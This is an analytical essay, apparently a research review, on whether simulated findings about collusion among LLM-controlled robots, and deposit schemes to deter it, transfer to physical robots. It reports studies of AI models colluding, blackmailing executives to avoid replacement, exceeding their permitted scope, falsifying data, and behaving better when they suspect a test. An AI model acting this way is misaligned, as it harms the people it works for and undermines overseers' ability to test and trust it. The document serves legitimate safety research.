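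In simulation, repetition can work very well when its assumptions hold. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) ran 5,000 trials of 500,000 steps. With a reasonably accurate detector, the system never came to trust a compromised link. Zero cases in 5,000 trials puts the true rate below about 0.06% at 95% confidence, but only for that simulation.

Waiting for more observations also takes time. In *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025) let the designer set how much confidence robots must have in their neighbours, balancing better coordination against faster completion of the task. A manager that settles deposits at the end of the day can collect much more evidence than one with 3 seconds to prevent a blockade.

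The manager can also compare a robot with its own record. *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) proposes a model in which every robot, honest or adversarial, has its own normal rates of missed objects and false detections. A car that has often stopped too far forward on solo patrols would then look less suspicious when it does so in front of the right arm. Colluders could exploit this by making mistakes on purpose on days when nothing is at stake.

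### Separating a motive from a fault

Requiring a detailed prediction is the best protection against accidental matches. Suppose an honest car blocks the right arm by mistake in 10% of rounds, at a random moment in the 100-second round. A false accuser that only has to predict a blockade will be right 10% of the time. If it must also name a 10-second window, it will be right about 1% of the time. The manager could require this precision in every report, but a true report would then fail if a slipping wheel made the car miss the window.

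Even with a perfect record of the car's position, the manager cannot tell why it stopped there. When collusion leaves few traces in the messages, the manager has to infer a motive from repeated behaviour. If an honest car were equally likely to stop in front of either arm by mistake, the chance of five mistakes in a row all blocking the right arm would be 1 in 32. But a faulty position sensor could produce the same pattern by sending the car to the same wrong place every time.

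The manager could tell these explanations apart by swapping the two arms. A car with a faulty sensor would keep stopping at the old place and would now block the left arm. A car that worked for the left arm would follow the right arm to its new position. This test needs several rounds, a task that allows the arms to trade places, and colluders that don't realise what the manager is doing. Liu and colleagues staged only one round, with two blocks, so their manager would have to rely on how closely the car's movements matched the report.

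## Whether the physical task is the same game

Premise 4, that the physical task gives the agents the same incentives as the simulated one, does not hold in the deposit study. Liu and colleagues simulated ten agents working through a long supply of small tasks, but their robots competed only once, for two blocks.

| Feature | Simulation | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Ten, of which two to five collude | Two arms and a car, of which one arm and the car collude |
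| Length of play | 1,000 time steps | One task |
| Rewards | 1,000 tasks at 100 each | Two blocks |
| Roles | All agents draw on the same pool | The arms collect blocks, the car can only help or hinder |
| Harm | A blocked agent can take another task later | A block taken by one arm is lost to the other |
| Ways to obstruct | Two kinds, chosen by the experimenters | Whatever the machines can do |

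Some of these differences make collusion more tempting for the robots. An honest agent in the simulation earned about 7,000, and by the earlier estimate each of two monopolists may have earned about 575 (8%) more. The left arm can only gain whole blocks, and an equal split gives it one, so a successful deal that gets it a second block doubles its income before it pays the car.

The car can't pick up blocks, so it earns none by staying honest and gains from any share the left arm offers. It can also block either arm, which is why it could auction its help. The simulated agents all do the same work, so none of them starts with this kind of leverage. The agent that controls supplies in Nakamura and colleagues' hospital task has similar leverage.

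The length of play has the opposite effect. The worst-case deposit is half the total profit from all tasks, which equals the pay for 500 tasks in the simulation but only the value of one block in the robot test. The paper's account of the robot test doesn't give the deposit's size. If a block was worth 100, like a simulated task, the recommended deposit of 2,000 would have been 20 times the worst-case figure. The robots may therefore have refused to collude simply because they had so little to gain.

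### Why repetition sustains collusion

In a single round, the left arm has no reason to pay the car once it has both blocks, but it does if they expect to meet again, because an unpaid car won't help a second time.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, calculate how patient two sellers must be to keep their prices high. Each seller follows a "grim trigger" strategy, which means that it colludes until the other cheats once and then never colludes again. They cite Friedman (1971) for this strategy, and Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) for the general result that sufficiently patient players can sustain collusion. Let δ be the value that a player places on the next round relative to the current one, from 0 to just under 1. Collusion lasts if, for both players,

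δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*),

where *T* is the profit from cheating a partner that still colludes, *R* the profit when both collude and *P* the profit when both compete. With profits of 5, 3 and 1, δ must be at least 0.5. If δ is simply the chance that there will be another round, the players must expect at least two rounds on average.

Reporting is a way of cheating that pays once. Suppose a coalition member gains *g* per round on top of its honest income, and can report once for a reward *B*, which ends the collusion. Continuing to collude is worth *g* + δ*g* + δ²*g* + …, which adds up to *g*/(1 − δ). Collusion therefore pays at least as well as reporting when

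*g*/(1 − δ) ≥ *B*.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Keppo and colleagues make this calculation, but it follows from the formula above if *T* = *B*, *R* = *g* and *P* = 0.

With the simulation's deposit of 1,000, a member of a two-robot coalition gets *B* = 1,000 for reporting its partner. If *g* is 50, collusion is worthwhile when δ is at least 0.95, which means an expected 20 rounds. The table shows how this applies to robots that play one round every 15 minutes, either in four-hour afternoons or over a year of 250 eight-hour days.

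| Expected length of play | Rounds | δ | Value of colluding | Does a reward of 1,000 deter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 1 | 0 | 50 | Yes |
| An afternoon | 16 | 0.9375 | 800 | Yes |
| Break-even | 20 | 0.95 | 1,000 | Only just |
| A year | 8,000 | 0.999875 | 400,000 | No |

The block task is in the first row, which is the easiest case for the scheme. A deposit that works for an afternoon could be hundreds of times too small for a year. The bound Liu and colleagues derive grows with the number of tasks, but an operator who runs robots indefinitely has no total to put into it. Liu and colleagues also note that repeated interaction stabilises collusive agreements, although they had their robots perform only a single task.

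Longer play also gives partners and the manager more chances to expose the collusion. Suppose each round carries a 1% chance that somebody exposes it and the colluder loses its own deposit of 1,000. Its expected gain falls from 50 to 40 per round, and it needs to expect 33 rounds instead of 20. At 5%, the colluder gains nothing on average, however long the robots work together. An operator who can't keep raising the deposit could instead use occasional checks that reliably catch one collusive round in 20.

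### How LLM agents respond to the length of play

Keppo and colleagues tested their prediction on pairs of agents running a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds per condition. The agents set prices without knowing the demand formula, and their prompts stated how much to value future profits. Two patient agents (δ = 0.95) settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. Two agents told to ignore future profits settled at the competitive level, and a pair with one agent of each kind settled 10% above it.

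Patience raised prices, as the theory predicts. But patient pairs of GPT-5-mini agents charged an average of $2.31, more than the $1.92 that would have maximised their joint profit.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The payoffs were the 5, 3 and 1 used above, and each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round. By the formula, cooperation can last in the first two cases but not in the third. The models' explanations mentioned the time horizon, but the models didn't all adapt to it. Google's models adjusted to changing conditions, while OpenAI's stayed highly cooperative even where this greatly lowered their scores. Most tournaments used small models that are now old,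 and each condition ran only once.

Some models may respond to how a prompt describes the game rather than reason about when it ends. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had Qwen 2.5 models choose how much to contribute to a shared pot. The models cooperated more when the game was open-ended than when it had a fixed length, but they didn't cut their contributions in a known last round, when nobody could retaliate. Teo also cites a benchmark of 25 models in which models did defect in the last round.

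Leaving the length of the game out of the prompt has had different effects in different studies. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents that weren't told the length seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, some models more than others. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma without knowing its length, and average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the final round. Robots whose prompts mention only today's task may therefore behave differently from robots told they will work together all year, even if their schedules are identical.

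An operator could try to shorten the robots' relationships by changing their partners. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), this reduced cooperation among people, who cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with shuffled partners. But the largest drop among the language models was from 93% to 88%, and one model's cooperation rose from 28% to 50%.

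Cahyono replaced one member of a colluding pair with a fresh agent while continuing to reward the agents for accepting each other's work. Within five episodes, collusion had formed again in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna and 13 of 15 with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. When both agents were fresh, it formed in only 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 runs, respectively. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer used a different model. An operator who replaces only the car may therefore find that the left arm soon colludes with the new car in the same way.

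Collusion can also continue when *g* is zero. Cahyono told colluding pairs that the reward had stopped, and they still colluded in 56% to 100% of later episodes, depending on the model. The condition *g*/(1 − δ) ≥ *B* predicts they would stop. Erasing both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended the collusion in every pair. The calculation can therefore identify deposits that are too small, but a deposit that passes it may still fail to deter robots that remember colluding.

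### What a short test can miss

Collusion may take several episodes to appear. Among the pairs that Cahyono studied, the second collusive episode came after an average of about six episodes for GPT-6-Luna, three for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and seven for Gemini. These averages leave out pairs that hadn't colluded twice within ten episodes.

One pair of agents that Luo and colleagues had trained to refuse collusion did so for seven episodes, then colluded in the eighth. One of the agents had learned after nearly every refusal that its verdict was wrong, and decided to put the reward first. Both refused again in the ninth. A seven-episode test would have recorded no collusion, and Liu and colleagues' robots had only one task.

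Agents that coordinate badly at first may also improve. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) varied the length of a cooperative task from 10 to 30 rounds. OpenAI's o3 completed an average of 15.2 tasks in 10 rounds and 80.0 in 30, a fivefold increase for three times as many rounds. The ranking of the models mostly stayed the same. A coalition of robots that fails at first could improve in the same way, although this experiment measured honest cooperation.

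### Group size

Collusion should be harder to sustain in larger groups, because each member has more partners to watch and more to gain by undercutting them. Keppo and colleagues tested this with groups of two to five patient sellers. They compared every group with the competitive price for two sellers, $1.47, but their demand formula implies lower competitive prices for larger groups, of about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. The last column compares each group with the competitive price for its own size.

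| Sellers | Rounds until prices settled | Average price | Above $1.47 | Above the competitive price for that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | Never within 1,000 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

On this measure, four sellers colluded about as strongly as two, and five still charged well above the competitive price. Group size had a clearer effect on speed, as larger groups took longer to settle or never did. All the sellers in a group had to coordinate, whereas Liu and colleagues' simulated coalitions could be as small as two of the ten agents, so the size of the whole group is a poor guide to how hard it is for a coalition to stay together.

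In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies as computer code for 20-round games. They then simulated users who copied whichever strategies earned more. In groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate and total payoffs were low. In one of the games, players have less incentive to contribute in larger groups. The system doubles each contribution and shares it equally, so a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. This smaller return would make a large coalition hard to maintain, but it would also weaken honest cooperation in a large fleet.

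Even agents that all want the same result coordinate worse in larger groups. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) studied a guessing game in which players saw only feedback on the group's combined result. Performance fell as groups grew, often more for LLMs than for humans, partly because LLM agents kept changing their guesses when already close. A deal between one robot arm and one car avoids most of these difficulties.

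### Unequal roles

Inequality between agents can weaken or support collusion, depending on what is unequal. When Keppo and colleagues paired a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, prices settled 21% above the competitive level, although this took 458 rounds. The larger model set a stable price and the smaller one learned to follow it. The arm and the car have a clearer division of labour from the start, since one can collect blocks and the other can obstruct. Their differences probably make a deal easier.

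Unequal information had the opposite effect. When only one of the two sellers could see the other's past prices, the price increase fell from 22% to 7%. With GPT-5-mini it fell by the same 15 percentage points, from 57% to 42%. The theory predicts a fall because a partner who can't see cheating can't punish it. If a partner detects cheating with probability ρ, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / [(*T* − *R*) + ρ(*R* − *P*)].

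With the same profits of 5, 3 and 1, detecting only a quarter of the cheating raises the minimum δ from 0.5 to 0.8, which means the game must last at least five rounds on average instead of two.

The perception errors that make the manager's work harder therefore also affect the colluders. If the car stops half a metre short, the left arm may be unable to distinguish cheating from wheel slip. Keppo and colleagues' formula assumes that honest colluders never appear to cheat, but honest robots sometimes would, and a partner following a grim trigger strategy would then end the deal by mistake.

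### Whether physical limits prevent collusion

A plan can also fail because the robots can't carry it out. Nakamura and colleagues list infeasible actions among the reasons agents might attempt collusion without achieving it. In tests by Leet and colleagues, general-purpose models often closed a gripper without grasping anything, so colluding arms controlled by such models would fail to carry out many of their plans.

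Such failures reduce the gains from collusion but don't remove them. Suppose an arm picks up 60% of the blocks it tries for, and the car's blockade of the other arm works 80% of the time. An honest left arm tries for one block and collects 0.6 on average. With the car's help, it collects 1.2 when the blockade works and 0.6 when it doesn't, for an average of 1.08. It gains 0.48 blocks, about half of what it would gain if the robots were flawless. The deal is still worthwhile if the car accepts a smaller share.

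Obstructing a path also takes much less skill than picking up a block. The car only has to drive a short distance and stop somewhere in the right arm's way, while a grasp can fail because of an error of less than a centimetre. The successful blockade in Liu and colleagues' test shows that physical limits don't rule out this kind of collusion, but it doesn't show how often it would work. Having two arms pass blocks to each other would be a harder test of the robots' abilities.

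Clumsiness may weaken the deposit scheme more than it weakens the coalition. If the manager rejects a report whenever the predicted blockade fails, the informer loses as much as from any other wrongly rejected report. By the earlier calculation, a 20% failure rate then cuts the expected reward for reporting in a coalition of two by 40%, but cuts the gain from collusion by only 20%. At a 50% failure rate, reporting earns nothing, while the colluders still get half their gain. The manager could avoid this by accepting a failed attempt as confirmation, but a car that stops short of the right arm is even harder to distinguish from one on an ordinary patrol.

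## Whether agents choose alike in simulation and in a robot

There is a good case for premise 5, that the agents make the same choices in both settings. When the left arm offers the car a share of the blocks, the car's language model reads a description of the scene, the offer and the rules, and accepts or refuses. A simulation can give the same model much the same description with the same payoffs. The model decides before the robots act on the offer, so slipping wheels and failed grasps can't affect that decision. The choice to collude could therefore carry over to robots even where the movements do not.

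An agent may choose differently in simulation and in a robot if the model reacts to something that differs between the two settings. It may behave better in simulation because it suspects a test, or it may fail to recognise a harm in a camera image when a written description would have stated it.

### Models that suspect a test

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models from several developers managed email for fictional companies and could blackmail an executive to avoid replacement. In one version, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment.

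| What Claude Opus 4 stated | Samples out of 500 | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 107 (21.4%) | 55.1% |
| Evaluation | 324 (64.8%) | 6.5% |
| Neither | 69 (13.8%) | Not given |

The model blackmailed more than eight times as often when it called the situation real as when it called it a test. The belief may not have caused the difference, because the model may have been more likely to call the situation a test when it was already unlikely to blackmail. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process behind its actions.

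Asking Claude Opus 4 whether its situation was real also seems to have changed its behaviour. Without the question, it blackmailed in 86% of samples when it faced replacement, and in 96% when its goals also conflicted with the company's. With the question, it blackmailed in at most 149 of 500 samples (30%), counting every undecided sample as blackmail. Anthropic suggests that models may assume a situation is real unless a prompt raises the issue.

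Newer models often write in their reasoning that they are probably in a test. Recognising this is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples at very high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. The figure for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at very high effort. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence of how Astra would otherwise behave. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 makes such statements significantly more often than earlier models.

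More realistic tasks can produce less awareness. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools, Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%, although that traffic came from a mix of models. Nakamura and colleagues chose realistic workplace tasks and interactive simulation for their collusion experiments partly because earlier research links both to lower awareness, but they didn't measure awareness in those experiments.

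A rough calculation shows how much awareness could distort a level claim. Let *a* be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, and *m* the collusion rate over all runs. If the model never colludes when it suspects a test, its collusion rate in the remaining runs is

*m* / (1 − *a*).

If the model sometimes colludes even when it suspects a test, the rate in the remaining runs is lower, so the formula gives an upper limit. Suppose an operator has promised to keep collusion below 5% and measures 2% in simulation. If the model suspects a test in half of the runs, the rate in the other half is at most 4%, and the promise holds. If it suspects a test in 90% of runs, the rate in the other 10% could be as high as 20%.

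The value of *a* is hard to establish. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always put its awareness into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined distinguish internally between evaluation and deployment. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), different measures of awareness are barely correlated, so one can't stand in for the others. Automated counts can also be too high. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), a model searched transcripts for signs of awareness, and manual review found that the positive results for models other than Claude were false or ambiguous.

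### Whether the suspicion changes conduct

A stronger test is to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and see whether it behaves worse. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by inhibiting the internal representations linked to that awareness. According to the company's system card, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model cooperated modestly more with misuse and harmful instructions, while other evaluations showed limited effects. Anthropic offers another explanation, that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognises misuse, including in real use.

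In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified the 5,000 neurons in each model whose activity changes most when the model writes that it is in a test, and fixed their activity at its average level for other text. The models almost stopped mentioning tests. One of them, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer harmful requests, but the loss of these mentions explained only 4–10% of that drop. About half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. Earlier experiments that suppressed awareness may therefore have weakened refusal directly, which would make awareness look more important than it is.

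Comparisons across different tests can also mislead. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* (2025), GPT-5 took fewer covert actions overall when it said it was in an alignment evaluation, but differences between the test environments explained the link. Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 2% of runs in an artificial environment and 20% in a realistic one, whether or not it mentions a test. It mentions a test in 80% of the artificial runs and 20% of the realistic ones. With equal numbers of runs in each environment, it misbehaves in 5.6% of all runs that mention a test and 16.4% of those that don't, even though awareness of the test has no effect.

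Awareness of being tested also did not explain the difference between two models in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test. This supports a ranking of the two models, but it can't rule out unstated awareness, and Astra's written reasoning is often shorter and less informative than its predecessor's.

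Most of this evidence suggests that models look somewhat safer in simulations than they would be in use, though probably by less than the gap between 6.5% and 55.1% implies. Without a deposit, this bias can't have hidden much collusion in Liu and colleagues' simulation, because the rate was already 100%. The bias matters more for the near-zero rates with large deposits. If some of those refusals came from a suspicion of being watched, the deposits had less effect than the rates suggest.

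The bias can also be toward more collusion in simulation. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes models that think their capabilities are being tested from those that think their safety is being tested, and links the first belief to greater compliance. A left arm that thinks the block task is testing its skill might therefore collude more than it would at work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in OpenAI's system card that, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. A model can therefore become careless if it believes nothing is real, though it can become more careful if it thinks somebody is judging its conduct.

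A model may still infer that it is being tested when it controls a real robot. Two small robot arms facing two red blocks look like a laboratory demonstration, and the model may recognize this from camera images. If so, its choices could match those in the simulation but change when the operator installs it in a working warehouse. A comparison between simulation and a laboratory robot would miss this change.

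### From text to cameras and movements

Even if a model treats the scene as real, it may choose differently when it is given camera images. Liu and colleagues' experiments can't isolate this effect. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 in the simulation but DeepSeek VL, which accepts images, on the robots, so the model itself changed. The ChatGPT and Gemini models were nominally the same in both settings, but the number of agents, their roles and the rewards changed along with the input.

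Anthropic's experiments come closer to comparing text with images, although they involve no robot. In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 read emails from screenshots and controlled a virtual mouse. It discovered that an executive was about to shut it down, found evidence of his affair and sent him a veiled threat. In the text version of the scenario, the same model blackmailed in 87% of samples. This supports the claim that the model can choose blackmail with either kind of input. But the screenshot demonstration has no reported rate, and a screenshot of emails still consists mostly of words.

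The car's model has to infer from a camera image that parking in a certain spot will keep the right arm from the blocks. Li and colleagues describe how an error in perception can lead to flawed reasoning, then to an unsafe plan and a dangerous action. If the model misjudges the right arm's reach, it may treat "wait beside the red blocks" as a harmless request, although it would have refused the same deal in a simulation that described the blockade in words. The left arm would then get its blockade without the car's model recognizing the deal as collusion.

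Agents in simulation sometimes say they will collude but don't. A robot's actions can also be worse than its words, which matters more for safety. In Anthropic's experiments, several models wrote that their plan was unethical and went ahead anyway. In the AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, which OpenAI describes, Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions (81%) but sometimes proceeded after only automated replies (27%). The models acted through software, so these results don't show how often a robot would do the same, but they are a reason to judge Liu and colleagues' robots by their movements rather than by their statements that they would not collude.

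Vision-language-action models produce movements rather than words. In a common design, the action model carries out short instructions from a language model. Training the language model to refuse deals doesn't train the action model to refuse them. If the car ran on an action model alone, an instruction to stop in front of the right arm would be just a driving task, and simulation results about how language models respond to offers would not apply.

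A robot's model also decides repeatedly in a control loop, unlike the agents in Nakamura and colleagues' one-choice tasks. If a model accepts a deal in 2% of decisions and the decisions are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one deal in 50 decisions is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. The true figure could be much lower if the model remembers its earlier refusals and sticks to them, or higher if the rules about deposits drop out of the prompt during a long shift. An agent that stores its experience is also vulnerable to corrupted memories, which Li and colleagues list among the causes of repeated unsafe behaviour.

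### A number in the prompt

The car has no bank account, and losing a deposit does nothing to the model that controls it, so the deposit can affect the car's choice only through the text that describes the deposit. The model may weigh the amounts in that text as a payoff-maximising agent would, or it may treat the text as a sign that the operator disapproves of collusion.

These explanations predict different behaviour. If the model compares payoffs, raising the deposit alone should make it more likely to refuse. Multiplying the deposit, the reward and the gains from collusion by ten should not affect its choice, nor should rewording the rules without changing the amounts. If the model responds to signs of approval, the wording could matter more than the amounts.

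Experiments with written rules show that wording can have a large effect without payment. In the table's examples, Anthropic's rules prohibited the model from using personal affairs as leverage or disclosing confidential information. The AISI made it more explicit that a simulated security exercise did not allow internet access. OpenAI's policy specified when the model should ask the user for approval.

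| Rule added | What the experimenters measured | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, direct prohibitions | Blackmail by Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 37% |
| Anthropic, direct prohibitions | Espionage by Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 75% |
| AISI, explicit limit on internet use | Out-of-scope actions by Astra | 12% (60 of 499) | 0.4% (2 of 500) |
| OpenAI, confirmation policy | Misaligned outcomes with GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |

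None of these rules came with a fine, so some of the effect that Liu and colleagues attribute to the deposit could come from the disapproval it implies, even though their rules don't forbid collusion outright. In Cahyono's experiment, naming the violation reduced collusion without any change in the penalty. Rewording the offer of a secret tool also changed the answers of the models that Zeng and Rudzicz tested.

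Models can be sensitive to small details of a prompt. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight goals that each conflicted with the company's plans, and the espionage rate ranged from 2% for putting ethical principles first to 84% for individual autonomy. The blogger thezvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, quotes a user whose informal test suggested that the self-preserving behaviour in Anthropic's study depended on one line of the system prompt. That test is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the results for the eight goals.

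In other experiments, Anthropic removed the conflict between the model's goals and the company's but kept the threat of replacement. The blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero for GPT-4.1 and from 67% to 6% for GPT-4.5, but only from 96% to 86% for Claude Opus 4. When Anthropic removed the threat as well, no model resorted to blackmail. The models' behavior therefore depended on whether they had a reason to misbehave, though to very different degrees.

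Raising the harm to others had no consistent effect. In a deliberately extreme scenario, ten models could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Seven cancelled the alert less often than they had blackmailed him, and Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell from 79% to 22%. The other three cancelled it more often, including DeepSeek-R1, whose rate rose from 79% to 94%. The scenarios differed in other ways too, but these results are no reason to assume that every model becomes more careful when it could injure someone.

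Explaining the harm may help when the temptation is weaker. OpenAI reports that in Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. The explanation didn't change the model's own payoff, so the model was responding to the consequences described.

The best evidence that the deposit also works as an incentive comes from Liu and colleagues, whose models generally colluded less as the deposit rose. But a model could respond to a larger number as a stronger warning without calculating anything. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that automatic sanctions reduced severe collusion, while a prohibition did not reliably do so. This suggests that consequences can affect behavior beyond the effect of a ban's wording.

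Nakamura and colleagues offer a useful way to separate the stated payoffs from the choices. They describe an agent as if it maximised

(1 − λ)*F*<sub>n</sub> + λ*F*<sub>c</sub>,

where *F*<sub>n</sub> is the intended objective, *F*<sub>c</sub> the coalition's objective and λ the weight on the coalition's objective. They distinguish the λ that a prompt specifies from the λ that an agent's behaviour implies, because the agent doesn't compute this number. A deposit in a prompt may likewise have a different weight in the model's choices from the one its designer intended.

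The same idea applies to the car's decision. If the model acts as if the deposit were worth only a fraction *w* of its stated value, the condition for refusing the deal changes from *pD* > *s* to *pwD* > *s*, where *p* is the chance of losing the deposit. With the earlier share *s* of 40 and deposit *D* of 200, a *w* of 0.25 means that *p* has to exceed 0.8 instead of 0.2. If *w* is 0.2 or less, even certain punishment doesn't outweigh the share.

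*w* may change when the deposit rules become a few lines in a long prompt full of camera images, positions and instructions to finish the task. In the simulation at temperature 0, DeepSeek stopped colluding only at twice the deposit that stopped Gemini. If both models expected the same gains and the same chance of punishment, DeepSeek acted as if each unit of deposit mattered about half as much as it did to Gemini. Changing the input could produce a similarly large difference within one model.

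The finding that deposits reduce collusion is therefore more likely to transfer to robots than the finding about how large the deposit must be. The announcement is part of the defence, so an operator who copies the deposit but rewrites the announcement has to measure the models' choices again, using the wording and camera images that the robots will receive.

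## Where simulated and physical robots have been compared

Liu and colleagues report collusion rates only for their simulation, so their work can't show how closely results from simulated and physical robots agree. Research on robot swarms, which are groups of simple robots without a central controller, offers indirect evidence. A group centred on the Université Libre de Bruxelles has tested defences against harmful swarm members in simulation and on hardware, and published both sets of results.

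The robots in these experiments follow programmed rules and do not negotiate. The experimenters decide in advance which robots misbehave and how. The results can therefore show whether a defence against misbehaviour works on real machines, but not whether robots would collude without being programmed to.

### A token economy

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, had small wheeled robots estimate how much of a black-and-white floor was white, which was always 25%. Each robot drove around at random, read the tiles beneath it and sent its estimate to a smart contract on a blockchain that the robots ran themselves. In the hardware runs, Byzantine robots always sent 0%. In some of the simulations they sent random estimates instead, and the results were very similar.

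Sending an estimate costs tokens. The contract gives every robot a basic income of tokens, at longer and longer intervals, and a reward for each estimate close enough to the swarm's average. A robot that keeps sending false estimates earns only the basic income, so it soon runs out of tokens and can't send more estimates.

The token economy, unlike an honesty deposit, also stops robots whose objectives give tokens no value, because robots can't take part without tokens. But it controls only what robots report, so it doesn't restrict where they drive.

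With 24 honest robots, the median error was 0.6 percentage points both on hardware and in simulation. When nine of the 24 were Byzantine, it stayed below 2.2 points. A plain average of nine estimates of 0% and fifteen of 25% would be 15.6%, an error of more than 9 points. Each setting had five runs on hardware and 20 in simulation.

Strobel and colleagues concluded that simulation and reality did not differ substantially. They then used the simulator to study swarms of up to 120 robots and runs of up to ten hours, longer than the real robots' batteries would last. The hardware comparison did not include swarms that large or runs that long, so it could have missed a problem that appears only in large swarms or after hours of wear.

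In one of the long simulated runs, two honest robots earned far fewer tokens than the other honest robots because they happened to send inaccurate estimates near the start, before they had seen much of the floor. The robots' sensing task, telling black from white directly beneath them, is also much easier than telling a blockade from a parking error, so the close agreement provides little evidence about premise 3.

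### Voting harmful robots out

The token economy was designed for a swarm with fixed membership, and a cleverer attacker can defeat it. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, simulated "smart" Byzantine robots that report estimates 9 percentage points below the swarm's average. The contract accepts any estimate within 10 points of the average, so these false estimates pull the average towards zero. A defence that works on real robots can therefore still fail against an attack the hardware test did not include.

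Zakir and colleagues let robots join during a run and vote to remove others. The procedure has four steps:

1. Each robot regularly checks the others' recent estimates. It suspects collusion if three or more are nearly identical, and otherwise looks for estimates unusually far from the average.
2. If at least half the swarm, and no fewer than five robots, propose a removal, the contract opens a vote.
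3. Each eligible robot submits a list of suspects.
4. The contract removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists and has at least five votes.

Byzantine robots can vote too, and they name honest robots whose estimates are closest to the average. To limit this, newcomers can vote only after contributing α valid estimates, where α is 1 or 10.

The hardware runs test whether the swarm can prevent a takeover. All the robots are honest at the start, every newcomer is Byzantine, and each removal brings in two more newcomers. Zakir and colleagues had to change the set-up because they had few robots with limited battery life, and they then ran new simulations with the same changes.

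| Setting | Main simulations | Hardware runs and matched simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Robots at the start | 12 | 8 |
| Arena | 3.55 m² | 1 m² |
| Time between checks | 500 s | 150 s |
| Wait before replacements join | None | 2 minutes |
| Maximum number of active robots | None | 24 |
| Runs per configuration | 10 simulated | 1 on hardware, 10 simulated |

In the main simulations, when α was 1, newcomers quickly gained the vote and removed honest robots, and the Byzantine share of the swarm reached 100%. When α was 10, the share peaked at 80% but fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, when no new Byzantine robots arrived.

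Zakir and colleagues tested each value of α twice on physical robots, once with simple Byzantine robots and once with smart ones. They report that the number of robots fell in a "qualitatively similar fashion" to the matched simulations, but give no numerical measure of the similarity.

A single hardware run per configuration can reveal a major failure, such as robots that lose contact and never complete a vote, but it can't measure a small difference between simulation and hardware. Even if the simulator were perfect, a hardware run's final count would fall outside the range of ten simulated runs 2 times in 11, ignoring ties. At least one of the four hardware runs would do so about 55% of the time.

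Matching the simulations to the hardware was a good choice because it rules out the changed settings as the cause of any remaining difference. But the match doesn't validate the main simulations, because the hardware swarm started out more than twice as crowded and its robots communicate only within 13 cm. Crowding affects this kind of defence. When Strobel and colleagues increased a swarm from 8 to 24 robots in the same arena, each robot's average number of connections rose from 0.24 to 0.91, and the swarm reached agreement noticeably faster.

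The defence is also slow. A vote stays open for five blocks, or at least 75 seconds at the default rate of one block every 15 seconds, and the robots check for suspects only every few minutes. These results therefore support premise 2 for harm that builds up gradually, but not for a blockade that begins three seconds after a deal.

### Deposits and a wall of robots

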